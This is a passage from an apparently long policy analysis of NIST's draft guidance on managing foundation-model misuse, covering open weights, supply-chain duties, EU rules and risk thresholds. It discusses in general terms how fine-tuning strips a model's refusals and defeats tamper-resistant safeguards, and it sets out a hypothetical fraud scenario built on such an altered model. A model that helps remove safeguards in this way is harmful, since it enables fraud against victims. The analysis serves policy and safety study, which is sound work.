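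Schuett and colleagues make this case most directly among the commenters. They want open developers to consider alternatives to publishing weights and to assess risks more thoroughly before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. They also think developers should not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

This last recommendation would mainly affect a company that led the field and wanted to give its best model away. A developer could still publish a model that matched the best closed one, and open models have usually been less capable than that. Schuett and his co-authors also say that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps hasn't been particularly helpful.

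Other safety groups support parts of the argument without applying them to open weights. MIRI wants protocols for quickly withdrawing models that turn out to be unacceptably dangerous, but a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In the summaries of their comments, neither MIRI nor the Center for AI Policy says what open-weight developers should do.

### What openness contributes

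Supporters of open models reply that this argument leaves out the advantages of openness. The AI Alliance says that open models let more people look for weaknesses, are easier to adapt to local needs and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. It quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which sees "significant value" in open models for strengthening cybersecurity. Mozilla warns that concentrating advanced research in ever fewer laboratories is also a risk, which NIST doesn't consider.

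Schuett and colleagues agree with much of this. They say open models allow new research and outside oversight, decentralise control, and are "particularly beneficial to society". So the disagreement is mostly about how these benefits should affect what NIST asks of developers.

Some benefits of releasing weights reduce misuse directly. A researcher with the weights can study why a model obeys a harmful request, and the answer may help protect closed models too. A hospital could use an open model to find flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. A developer should include these effects when it estimates how much harm a release will do. More competition may be just as valuable, but it doesn't make a phishing campaign less likely to succeed, so a developer has to weigh it against the risk.

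The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Mozilla says there is strong evidence that open source makes software safer, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says access to weights lets people quickly find and patch flaws. Users of ordinary software install patches because the flaws put them in danger. But a criminal has no reason to install a patch that stops a model from helping with a crime, and can keep using the old version. Public scrutiny can therefore make the next model safer and protect honest users of the current one, but it can't fix the copies criminals already have.

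### What changed in the second draft

NIST addressed the complaint about wording best. It renamed Objective 3 from "Manage the risks of model theft" to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". Under Practice 3.1, developers now first consider whether unauthorised access would increase misuse risk. It would not for weights that anyone may download, so their developers can move on to the next objective. The change clarifies the policy more than it alters it, since the first draft already limited the objective to cases where protection was necessary.

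Mozilla suggested replacing "model theft" with "Unauthorized Model Replication" or "Malicious Model Adaptation". NIST chose a different term and added to the glossary that the term's relevance may depend on how a developer deploys a model. The AI Alliance proposed limiting confidentiality to proprietary models, but NIST didn't adopt that limit. NIST was right not to, because open developers can have secrets too. If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer has to keep it private and protect it from theft.

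NIST replaced the row in Appendix B about access to weights with a suggestion to release models in stages. A developer might first offer the model through an API "to understand its impacts" and publish the weights later, or start with a small group, such as cybersecurity professionals who can fix flaws before criminals find them. NIST still warns that developers can do very little to reverse the release of weights. But it now presents publishing them as the last step of a careful process, which is much closer to what open developers wanted.

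In a staged release, the developer offers the model through an API before releasing the weights, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. But the evidence it collects is incomplete, because API users can't remove the safeguards or freely modify the model. Criminals who know the weights are coming may also wait for them. Staged release suits large companies best, because a small project may be able to upload a file but not run a service for thousands of users.

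Mozilla had asked for "gradients of access", a scale from a chat window to a full download with the risks of each step. NIST didn't define one, and it removed the short list of access levels from the practices on deployment, along with the warning about monitoring open weights. The practice on red-teaming still includes a similar range, as developers consider attackers with anything from limited API access to the weights themselves.

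NIST's response to the complaint about impossible practices was mixed. It removed "Where possible" from Practice 6.1, along with the recommendation about models that people run independently. It now asks developers to consider how they have deployed a model and to track misuse with researchers, cloud companies, police and others. In Appendix B, NIST suggests that developers who have published weights maintain a way for people to report misuse and work with hosting platforms to counter versions of the model designed for misuse.

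The AI Alliance had asked for something similar, a system for collecting feedback on problematic outputs. This gives open developers a practical task that the first draft lacked. But developers will learn much less this way than by monitoring an API, because scam victims rarely know that a model wrote the message, let alone which model.

In Practice 6.2, NIST no longer lists restricting access as an example of how to respond to misuse. It now lists strengthening safeguards and adding new ones, but a developer can't do either for copies already on other people's computers, just as it can't restrict access to them. NIST kept the advice to learn from incidents when the developer can't reduce access.

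NIST's changes did the least for small developers. The agency added one sentence to the scope section, saying that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer", but didn't create tiers or specify which practices a small developer could simplify or skip. NIST does suggest in Practice 7.2 that developers share threat profiles with one another and the public, partly to save resources. This could help a small project that can't afford its own experts on chemical weapons, if larger companies share what they know.

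### Testing and protecting open models since the drafts

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, show what a more thorough assessment can involve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and improve the model. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

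Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This method largely avoids the problem of removable safeguards, because the developer tests the model as an attacker might use it. It is also consistent with the second draft, in which NIST recommends fine-tuning a model to get its best performance in tests. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and attackers will have years to find better training methods. The method also doesn't address the complaint about cost, because few small developers could afford a similar study.

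In both drafts, NIST also suggests training models in ways that make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards. It reported that these safeguards survived much more fine-tuning than earlier ones. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then tested this method and another, and found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat them. A developer that tests only a few attacks may therefore greatly overestimate the strength of its safeguards.

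In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning dangerous material by removing texts related to biological threats from their training data. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such texts and showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. The method may also be less useful against hacking, because a model that is good at ordinary programming already has many of the necessary skills.

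How much these protections matter depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, it put the average gap at about three months. Epoch used different measures for the two estimates, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by three quarters. Either estimate could soon be out of date.

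In the earlier example, the damage from an open release lasted two years. If a company published the best model in the world and other open models caught up after one year, the expected damage would fall from $12 million to $6 million. If they caught up after three months, it would be $1.5 million, not much more than the $1 million expected with an API. A short gap therefore weakens the case against any single open release. But every developer could make the same argument. A short gap also leaves banks, hospitals and governments only a few months to prepare after a dangerous new ability appears in a closed model.

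## Who in the supply chain is responsible for preventing misuse

A foundation model usually passes through several organisations before it reaches the person who misuses it. The initial developer trains the model, often on computers rented from a compute provider such as a cloud company. If the developer publishes the weights, a hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores the files and helps people find them. An adapter downloads the model and changes it, perhaps by fine-tuning it on legal documents. An application developer builds a product around the result, and a distribution platform, such as an app store, offers it to users. The chain is shorter for a closed model, because the developer or a partner runs it and the application developer pays to send it questions.

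NIST wrote the first draft almost entirely for the initial developer, who has the most say in what a model can do, who can access it and what safeguards it has. NIST says that other parties, including deployers (organisations that put a model into use), auditors and government agencies, also play important roles, "but they are not the focus of this document". It encourages them to share information and to build protections into their own systems, but doesn't specify any.

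NIST makes one exception, for cloud companies that lead the deployment of another firm's model and so influence who can use it and with what safeguards. It says that such a partner has "expanded opportunities and responsibilities" to manage misuse.

NIST had good reason to write for developers, since the executive order called for guidelines that would enable "developers of AI" to red-team their models and included nothing comparable about app stores. But several commenters thought this focus was unfair to developers and would work badly.

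### The case for spreading responsibility

Some commenters argue that a model's risk depends on how people use it, and that deployers see this use while the initial developer often doesn't. They therefore want NIST to give each duty to whoever can best carry it out.

The AI Alliance's *Comment on NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* gives the fullest version. The Alliance describes an organisation that builds an application on a model it didn't make. The organisation has to define the task, choose a model, collect data, adapt the model, correct its behaviour, evaluate the risks, and deploy and monitor the application. Different parties carry out these steps, and each step can add or reduce risks. The initial developer may be involved in almost none of them.

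The Alliance's example of summarising lunch options and terrorist threats is more about mistakes than misuse. A better example would be an application that summarises everything a named person has posted online. Recruiters could use it to check applicants, and a stalker could use it to follow a former partner. The initial developer would see the same kind of request in both cases, if it saw any. The company that runs the application knows more about its customers and could notice an account that looks up the same person forty times in a week.

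The AI Alliance suggests that NIST either cover everyone in the supply chain or limit the guidance to risks that developers are in a unique position to reduce. Otherwise, the Alliance says, developers would have to "micromanage" what deployers do and involve themselves in the operation of independent businesses. That overstates what NIST wanted in the first draft. A developer would ask its distribution partners to watch for misuse and would publish the steps that deployers should take, but it wouldn't have to approve anyone's product.

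SIIA applies the argument to particular objectives, saying that measuring misuse risk (Objective 4) depends heavily on "how models are used and by whom" and that collecting information about misuse after deployment (Objective 6) involves everyone who deploys or uses the model. It also points out that NIST's own profile of generative AI risks takes a broader view, covering the whole AI lifecycle. In their article about the letter, Abbate and Lekas add the parties "acting in-between developers and deployers", who are easy to overlook because they neither build the original model nor deal with its users.

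The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees, citing NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, under which actors have different responsibilities "depending on their roles in the lifecycle". It thinks the first draft puts "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers, and asks NIST to clarify roles through fine-tuning. TechNet, a network of technology company executives, also says developers, deployers and users have crucial roles.

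Developers would obviously like to share the work of preventing misuse, but SIIA also asked for more guidance for its members that deploy AI. Groups outside business raised the issue as well. The Center for American Progress had wanted recommendations for third parties, and the Center for Democracy & Technology says it had raised the role of other actors in its earlier comments.

### Where the argument is weaker

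The argument that deployers are well placed to see and prevent misuse works best when the deployer is honest and the user isn't. It works badly when a gang downloads a model and runs its own scam service, because the deployer is then the criminal and won't prevent the misuse even though it can.

Only the initial developer decides what goes into the original training data, whether to train the model to refuse dangerous requests before anyone else receives it, and whether to publish the weights. An adapter can try to remove a model's knowledge of viruses, but this changes only the adapter's copy. The AI Alliance accepts that developers should take some steps before release.

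Acting early can also be cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 firms build products on a published model. The developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data once, for $2 million. If each firm instead installed its own $10,000 filter, the total would be $10 million. Those filters would also be less effective, because a terrorist could download the original model and avoid all 1,000 products. For scams the comparison might go the other way, since they rely on ordinary email writing, which no developer can filter out of a model.

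Sharing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it. Suppose a developer, a hosting platform, an application developer and an app store could each stop half of the misuse that reaches it. If all four try and their checks fail independently, one case in sixteen gets through (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), but if each relies on the other three, every case does. Each firm has some reason to rely on the others, because it pays the full cost of its own checks while most of the benefits go to other people.

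The AI Alliance objected to vaguely shared responsibility. It wanted NIST to explain how to "allocate" the evaluation of risk among downstream developers, deployers and users, and to assign responsibility for each risk to the party best able to reduce it. A clear allocation would tell each firm what it can't leave to others. But it is hard to decide who is best able to act, since every party can usually name another that is better placed. Concentrating responsibility on developers doesn't avoid the problem, because deployers may then assume that the developer has taken care of everything.

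### The eight groups in the second draft

NIST responded by adding Section 3, which covers the rest of the supply chain. NIST names eight groups there, describes what each can do, and points most of them to the most relevant objectives.

| Group | What NIST says it can do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Protect weights with physical and digital security, and work with developers to match the protection to the risk | 3 (unauthorised access) |
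| Model hosting platforms | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for evidence of misuse and report it | 6 (monitoring and response), 7 (disclosure) |
| Adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the initial developer's information and manage the risks of their own designs and uses | All if necessary, especially 5 (mitigation before deployment) and 6 |
| Distribution platforms | Adopt terms of service, add safeguards to models that people can use directly, monitor and report | 6, 7 |
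| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Complement developers' own assessments, help define standards and make audits more reliable | 1 (identifying risk), 4 (measurement), 5, 6 |
| Academics and external researchers | Develop new safeguards and better ways to measure and manage risk | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, share information and strengthen society's defences | None |
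| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | None |

In the draft, NIST treats cloud companies mainly as guards for other companies' model weights. But cloud companies also rent machines to people who remove a model's safeguards or run large-scale scams. NIST lists cloud companies among the partners that can help developers track misuse, but in Section 3 it doesn't suggest that cloud companies look for misuse by their own customers. Perhaps it wanted to avoid encouraging them to read customers' data.

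NIST refers hosting platforms, which carry datasets as well as models, to the objectives on monitoring and disclosure, but not to those on measuring or mitigating risk before deployment. A platform could therefore follow its part of Section 3 without testing any model before listing it. Testing every upload would be impractical for a site that accepts files from anyone, but a platform could reasonably test the few that become popular.

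Adapters, application developers and deployers receive the most demanding advice, which is to review all seven objectives if necessary. This is sensible because an adapter can remove the initial developer's safeguards and an application developer can add new ones. But the three differ greatly in how much they can see of a model's use. An adapter who uploads a model may never learn who uses it, while a deployer can often see every conversation.

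NIST's category of distribution platforms includes sites that host the outputs of models but not the models themselves, such as a social network full of fake investment videos. The operator of such a site may know nothing about the model but can report what it finds to others in the supply chain.

The other four groups mostly supply knowledge. For instance, evaluators can bring evidence of real harm into risk assessments, and users can report a flaw that a developer missed. Only governments can compel anyone to act on that knowledge, through the courts and police.

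### What a platform or deployer still can't learn from it

Section 3 now includes a short description of a hosting platform's role, and is a real improvement on a single sentence of encouragement. The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the new recommendations but noted that developers remain the focus.

Most of the advice to these actors is optional even by the standards of a voluntary document. NIST opens the section by saying that they "should" adopt suitable processes and collaborate, but it nearly always says that they "can" take particular steps. It gives developers plainer instructions, such as "Monitor", "Request" and "Establish". The choice of verb has no legal effect, but a platform that does nothing could fairly say that the steps were optional.

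The more serious gap is that NIST gives no rule for overlapping duties. It encourages hosting platforms, distribution platforms and deployers all to monitor for misuse, but doesn't say who should act first or who should step in if that party fails. It says initial developers "may share responsibility with downstream actors" in many cases, but doesn't specify which cases. It also removed the passage about cloud companies that lead a deployment, which was the closest the first draft came to a rule. Such a company presumably now counts as a deployer.

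The objectives themselves are still addressed to developers, so some of the advice doesn't suit hosting platforms. Objective 6 includes advice to monitor such platforms, and Objective 7 includes advice to publish the results of a model's evaluations, which a platform probably never carried out. A cloud company can apply Objective 3 more easily, since protecting weights involves much the same work whoever owns them.

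NIST may have been right not to divide duties in more detail. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum asked for "guidance for AI developers", so other actors were always likely to get less attention. A detailed division might also have influenced who pays damages after a crime, which a standards agency has reason to leave to courts and legislatures. But NIST could have said who should normally act first without deciding who is liable.

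### Changes outside Section 3

NIST also refers to the supply chain more often in the practices. In Practice 6.1, it replaced "websites" with "model hosting platforms" among the places developers monitor for misuse. The guidance still calls for developers to ask distribution channels to monitor for misuse and share what they find. The list of partners for tracking real incidents now includes downstream adapters and the platforms that distribute content.

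Practice 7.2 changed more. In the first draft, NIST asked developers to share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could hold them to account, for example by publicising failings. In the second, the recipients are other developers, downstream deployers and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate". The second version is more useful to an application developer who needs to know how a model's safeguards work, but a business partner has less reason than an independent body to expose a developer's mistakes.

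NIST also added a row to the table of example mitigations in Appendix B, on working with others to protect people in the real world. It gives three examples:

- fixing weaknesses in infrastructure with cybersecurity professionals;
- improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that it is harder to obtain material for a biological attack;
- improving filters and other protections against AI-enabled fraud.

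These measures have an advantage over most safeguards because they don't depend on which model the criminal uses. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer even if the scammer used a model whose refusals had been removed.

### An altered model used for fraud

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a large language model. An adapter fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uploads the altered version to a hosting platform. A small firm uses that version in an app that writes marketing messages, and sells the app through an app store. A gang subscribes and uses the app to impersonate banks.

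| Stage | Who can see the danger | Who can prevent it | What anyone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the model | The company, from its tests | The company | Very little, once others have copies |
| The adapter removes the refusals | The adapter, and possibly a cloud company whose machines the adapter rents | The adapter | The adapter can delete the altered copy |
| The adapter uploads the result | The hosting platform and anyone who tries the model | The adapter and the platform | The platform can stop further downloads from its site |
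| The firm builds the app | The firm, if it tests the model | The firm, by adding filters or choosing another model | The firm can replace the model |
| The app store lists the app | The store, from its review and from complaints | The store | The store can remove the app |
| The gang sends the messages | The firm, if the model runs on its servers; messaging services, banks and victims | The firm, messaging services and banks | The firm can close the account, and a bank may recover some money |

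Under the first draft, the company assesses the risk before releasing a model and decides whether it is acceptable. NIST also wants the company to publish steps for downstream developers, which might include filtering messages that claim to come from a bank.

After publishing the model, the company can do much less because it can't watch copies on other people's machines. It could still ask the hosting platform to look for misuse. NIST defines distribution channels to include access to a fine-tuned version from a third party, so the altered model would arguably count. But the first draft gives no specific advice to the platform, the adapter, the firm or the app store.

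Under the second draft, each party has a description to consult. The adapter would assess the risk of misuse before uploading the model and would find it hard to justify removing the refusals without putting anything in their place. An adapter who wanted to help criminals would ignore the guidance. The cloud company would learn how to protect weights, but that doesn't help here because the weights are available to anyone.

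The hosting platform has a harder decision, because it has to judge why someone removed a model's refusals. NIST suggests terms of service that reduce misuse, and suggests that developers work with platforms against versions "intended to increase misuse". That intent is easy to see when a page advertises the model for scams, but harder to judge when the page says only that the model never refuses. Some people remove refusals because they want to write violent fiction, and some researchers do it to test what a model can do. NIST itself suggests giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

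The firm is the first party likely to see the fraud itself. If the model runs on its servers, it can notice that one customer sends thousands of messages about frozen bank accounts and close that customer's account the same day. The second draft is most useful here, because NIST points the firm to the objectives on mitigating risk before deployment and monitoring afterwards. If the app runs the model on each customer's phone, the firm may see no more than the initial developer does.

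Suppose a bank traces the messages and complains. The company that developed the model can say it trained the model to refuse, and whoever adapted the model can say the firm selling the app chose to do so without filters. The firm can reply that it used a model the platform offered openly, and the platform can say nobody had reported the model. Each has a case under the second draft, because NIST encourages all of them to manage misuse but does not rank their responsibilities. I think a simple rule would help, though it would not settle the dispute. Whoever removes a safeguard should be responsible for the misuse that this makes possible, and whoever deploys the model should check which safeguards remain.

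If the gang builds the app itself, the honest firm is no longer involved, and the gang doesn't need an app store either. That leaves the hosting platform to act before the fraud, and messaging services, banks and the police to act once it begins. If the gang also removes the model's refusals itself, it doesn't need the platform's altered copy. The initial company's decision to publish the model is then the last point at which anyone in the AI supply chain could reliably have prevented the fraud. This is the strongest reason for keeping initial developers at the centre of the guidance, although it matters less if the gang could have used another model just as easily.

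### How the EU treats those who modify a model

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain part of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) has tried to specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle, but considers changes by others separately.

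Someone else who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Systemic risk here means large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The original provider may still have duties, so both can be responsible.

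If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, fixed figures apply instead. The law firm Freshfields gives them as a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. But someone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for such models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

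These rules would probably miss the adapter in the fraud example. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need more than a year to reach the lower of the two fixed figures and more than a century to reach the higher one. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has added to a model, but removing a safeguard takes very little of it, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Llama 2. The European Commission could still decide that the change had significantly increased systemic risk, since its test is only indicative and it says each case needs its own assessment.

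The company that first develops a model would have firmer duties in Europe than under either of NIST's drafts. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would have to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, even if it had published the weights. It would also have to tell firms that build on the model about the model's capabilities, limits and acceptable uses, a step NIST only recommends. Providers of less advanced open-source models may be exempt from supplying that information.

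The guidelines aren't binding, but the AI Act is, and the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce these obligations with fines. However, an adapter who removes a model's refusals will usually fall below the EU's threshold for holding a modifier responsible. NIST's second draft does cover that adapter, but following it is voluntary.

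## How firmly the guidance should bind: thresholds, stopping and disclosure

NIST can describe when a careful developer would stop building a model and how much to tell outsiders about that decision, but it can't order anyone to stop. Some commenters wanted this advice to be firmer, while others feared that lawmakers would turn it into rules that were impossible to follow.

### Thresholds in the first draft

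A risk threshold is a level of misuse risk, set in advance, that an organisation treats as unacceptable. Risk tolerance is its general willingness to accept risk in pursuit of its aims. A company might tolerate a little extra fraud because its model helps millions of honest people, but not any noticeable increase in the chance of a pandemic. It could then set thresholds based on this tolerance, such as no more than $1 million a month in additional phishing losses.

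NIST's first draft uses the terms "risk tolerance" and "risk thresholds" without defining either. The first appears in the heading of Practice 3.2, and the second in a recommendation under it. Schuett and colleagues complain that the two seem interchangeable. They also point out that the recommendation applies a threshold to model theft, which is only one factor in the risk of harm. A 10% chance of theft shouldn't lead to the same decision for a harmless model as for one that can design pathogens.

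In the first draft, thresholds matter at three points in a model's life:

- **Planning (Practice 2.1).** The developer sets a threshold for each threat profile, based on the harm it expects if the misuse succeeds. It weighs the model's benefits and adjusts the threshold as circumstances change.
- **Development (Practice 3.2).** The developer combines the model's expected dangerous abilities with the probability of theft. It adjusts or halts development until the risk is within its thresholds.
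- **Release (Practice 5.3).** The developer releases the model only if it is managing the misuse risk adequately, which means at least staying within its risk tolerance. Otherwise it considers whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

In the earlier phishing example, the estimated harm fell from $2.5 million a month to $500,000 because of a modest error about how persuasive the messages were. A company with a threshold of $1 million would hold back the model on the first estimate and release it on the second. A rival with a threshold of $3 million would release the same model on either estimate. Both companies would be following NIST's first draft, because each developer chooses its own threshold.

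### What commenters wanted made firmer

MIRI says in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) that developers shouldn't set risk thresholds alone. At a minimum, independent experts and the public should be able to criticise the thresholds, and ideally qualified third parties would set or approve them.

MIRI also wants thresholds to be numerical. Its example is a promise not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Developers could base such figures on those used in other dangerous industries.

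A limit like this is very hard to check. If a developer's only evidence were past releases, none of which had caused such a disaster, it would need about 3,000 of them to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. The limit also applies to each release separately, so if companies made 100 releases a year, each exactly at the limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be nearly 10%. And a model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a million people would pass, although that amounts to 500 expected deaths. A developer could fix this last problem with stricter limits for larger disasters.

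MIRI concedes that there are no good methods for telling whether a model has crossed such a threshold. It therefore recommends a safety case for the most severe risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone independent of the developer would assess it.

Schuett and colleagues also want safety cases, but they don't think a comparison between a risk estimate and a risk threshold should determine whether a developer releases a model. They ask NIST to recognise several kinds of threshold. The examples below are invented.

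| Kind of threshold | What defines it | Example for a model that can hack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | No more than $1 million a month in extra losses from cyber attacks |
| Capability threshold | The model's abilities, together with adequate mitigations | If the model can break into a simulated company network unaided, offer it only to vetted customers and monitor its use |
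| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations | Don't release any model that can shut down a simulated power grid unaided |
| Training compute threshold | The computing power used in training | Run extra tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |

Schuett and colleagues think developers can evaluate capability thresholds more reliably than risk thresholds, because a company can test in advance whether its model can break into a simulated network but can only guess how much money criminals will make with it. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since people ultimately care about harm rather than test scores. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds.

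Under their proposal, a developer would release a model only if it lacked the dangerous ability or had adequate mitigations. They also want developers of the most capable models to assess how close those models are to a threshold, which would give developers time to prepare better safeguards before they need them.

This is firmer than the first draft in some ways and more lenient in others. A failed capability test is harder to explain away than an uncertain risk estimate, but deciding how much hacking ability is too much still takes guesswork, because it depends on the harm that hackers would do. NIST would have to accept several ways of making that judgement. Schuett and colleagues suggest adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, or looking at the risks people already accept in daily life.

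Their safety case is meant to bring this reasoning together. Companies in nuclear energy and aviation already write safety cases, and Schuett and colleagues would expect one for any dual-use model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. At first, the developer might claim only that a model below certain capability thresholds wouldn't pose an unacceptable risk, and that this model is below them. The developer would release the model only after the case had passed an internal review, with outside input where appropriate.

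Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the developer to explain why its precautions are sufficient, which may expose an untested assumption. But a company's own staff would write and review the case, and they would usually know that their employer wanted to release the model. The independent assessor MIRI proposed would help, though few people may be both qualified and independent.

MIRI adds that developers should commit in advance to halting development or limiting deployment if specific tests show that a model has certain abilities. MIRI calls these commitments "red lines" too, although its definition lets a developer restrict the model instead of withholding it. For powerful models, it prefers access through an API to a release of the weights, which the developer couldn't reverse.

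The Center for AI Policy made more modest requests. In the summary of its letter, it praises the thresholds and doesn't ask for firmer ones. It mainly wants NIST to say who should read each piece of documentation and when developers should carry out each practice. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) asks for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds, threat profiles and bounty programmes. Those details would make the guidance more useful to developers without necessarily making it stricter.

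### SIIA's fear that the advice would become law

SIIA, a trade body, points out in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that policymakers have begun to put NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado's AI law. It fears that a legislature or regulator will require companies to follow individual practices even where nobody yet knows how to carry them out. A developer can now ignore a bad recommendation and explain why, but might not be able to if the recommendation became law.

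SIIA's main example is the deployment objective. SIIA expects any developer to find this objective extremely difficult to meet, and says it may be impossible for developers of open models. It calls a developer's own risk tolerance a "subjective" benchmark and predicts that people will expect developers to reduce the possibility of harm to zero.

NIST doesn't ask for zero risk, and a developer that weighs benefits against risks, as the first draft recommends, will normally accept some. But SIIA is concerned about how others would use the text. A court that has just heard from the victims of an attack may not be sympathetic to a company that had written down an acceptable number of attacks. However, a law that only required companies to stay within their own risk tolerance would be nearly useless, since a company could comply by tolerating more. To make the law effective, a legislature would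 have to set its own limit, and NIST doesn't help it choose one.

SIIA and MIRI both say that current methods can't support everything in the first draft, and both want NIST to distinguish what developers can do now from what they may be able to do later. SIIA concludes that NIST should expect less of developers until the science improves, but MIRI thinks it may be wrong to release a powerful model widely while its abilities are so uncertain, and writes that uncertainty "often calls for greater caution".

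SIIA's position is more persuasive for fraud and MIRI's for pandemics, as with the earlier question of waiting for evidence. Neither group divides its advice by type of risk, though MIRI recommends an independently assessed safety case only for the most severe risks.

SIIA also wanted NIST to work with Task Force 5.1, part of US AISI's research consortium, before finishing the guidance. Abbate and Lekas write that getting the guidance right is more important than publishing it quickly. Schuett was a member of the task force, so its involvement wouldn't necessarily have made the guidance milder.

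Two state laws help test SIIA's prediction. Colorado's law refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is finished and much more general than the draft guidance on misuse. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is closer in subject to the draft. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Guidance from NIST could influence what counts as best practice, but describing how one uses a standard is a much lighter duty than following every recommendation in it.

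SB 53 also requires these developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, which are similar to the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues wanted from NIST. Judging how accurate SIIA's prediction was overall would require checking New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in the same way.

### What NIST softened

In the second draft, NIST weakened most of its advice about stopping.

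| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Identify a level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable | Match the model's expected abilities to appropriate mitigations |
| Practice 3.2 | Compare predicted risk with risk tolerance before developing a more dangerous model; adjust or halt until the risk of theft is within thresholds | Maintain adequate security; adjust or halt after learning of an increased risk of unauthorised access |
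| Practice 5.3, heading | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
| Practice 5.3, if the risk is too high | Consider whether the release should be "modified, delayed, or canceled" | Consider whether it should be "modified or delayed" |
| Appendix B, withdrawing a model already in use | If it displays "significant" misuse risk | If it displays "sufficiently extreme" misuse risk |
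| Appendix B, stopping development | Change the development plan significantly, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan significantly, which may include delaying development |

The last row of Appendix B still has a heading about stopping development, but the text below it now suggests nothing stronger than delay. Halting still appears in Practice 3.2, where NIST's fifth recommendation on security is that developers build a model that depends on secrecy only when the risk of unauthorised access is low enough. NIST makes no similar recommendation for a model that is secure against theft but would be dangerous if ordinary users had access to it.

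The practices no longer mention risk thresholds, though they still mention risk tolerance. Under Practice 2.1, developers consider risk in the context of their tolerance, and under Practice 5.3, they record why they judged a release to be within it. A company therefore still needs some idea of how much risk is too much, but NIST no longer explains how to set a limit or includes thresholds in the suggested documentation. An outsider reading a company's records might learn which safeguards it chose but not what level of risk would have made it stop.

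NIST also changed the meaning of the margin of safety. In the first draft, it was the gap between the estimated risk and the organisation's risk tolerance. In the second, it is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. This gap allows for error, but a developer can't tell whether it is large enough without also knowing how much risk it will accept.

NIST may have made these changes to be honest about the state of the science. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, advice to set one may produce impressive documents without improving safety much. Matching mitigations to a model's abilities relies on things a developer can test. It also resembles part of what Schuett and colleagues proposed, and they want more from developers.

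The other reading is that NIST made the guidance easier to satisfy. Under the first draft, a developer that couldn't control a model's risks would have to consider cancelling the model. Under the second, it could carry out every practice without considering whether to build the model at all. NIST could have replaced risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably, but it adopted only half of that idea. It asks developers which safeguards each capability needs, but doesn't say plainly that they must wait until those safeguards work.

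Each reading explains some of the edits. The weakness of current measurements is a good reason to rewrite Practice 2.1, but not to remove the mention of cancellation. If testers found that a model reliably guides beginners through making a dangerous virus, and that every safeguard fails within a day, the developer wouldn't need a precise risk estimate to see that it might have to abandon the release.

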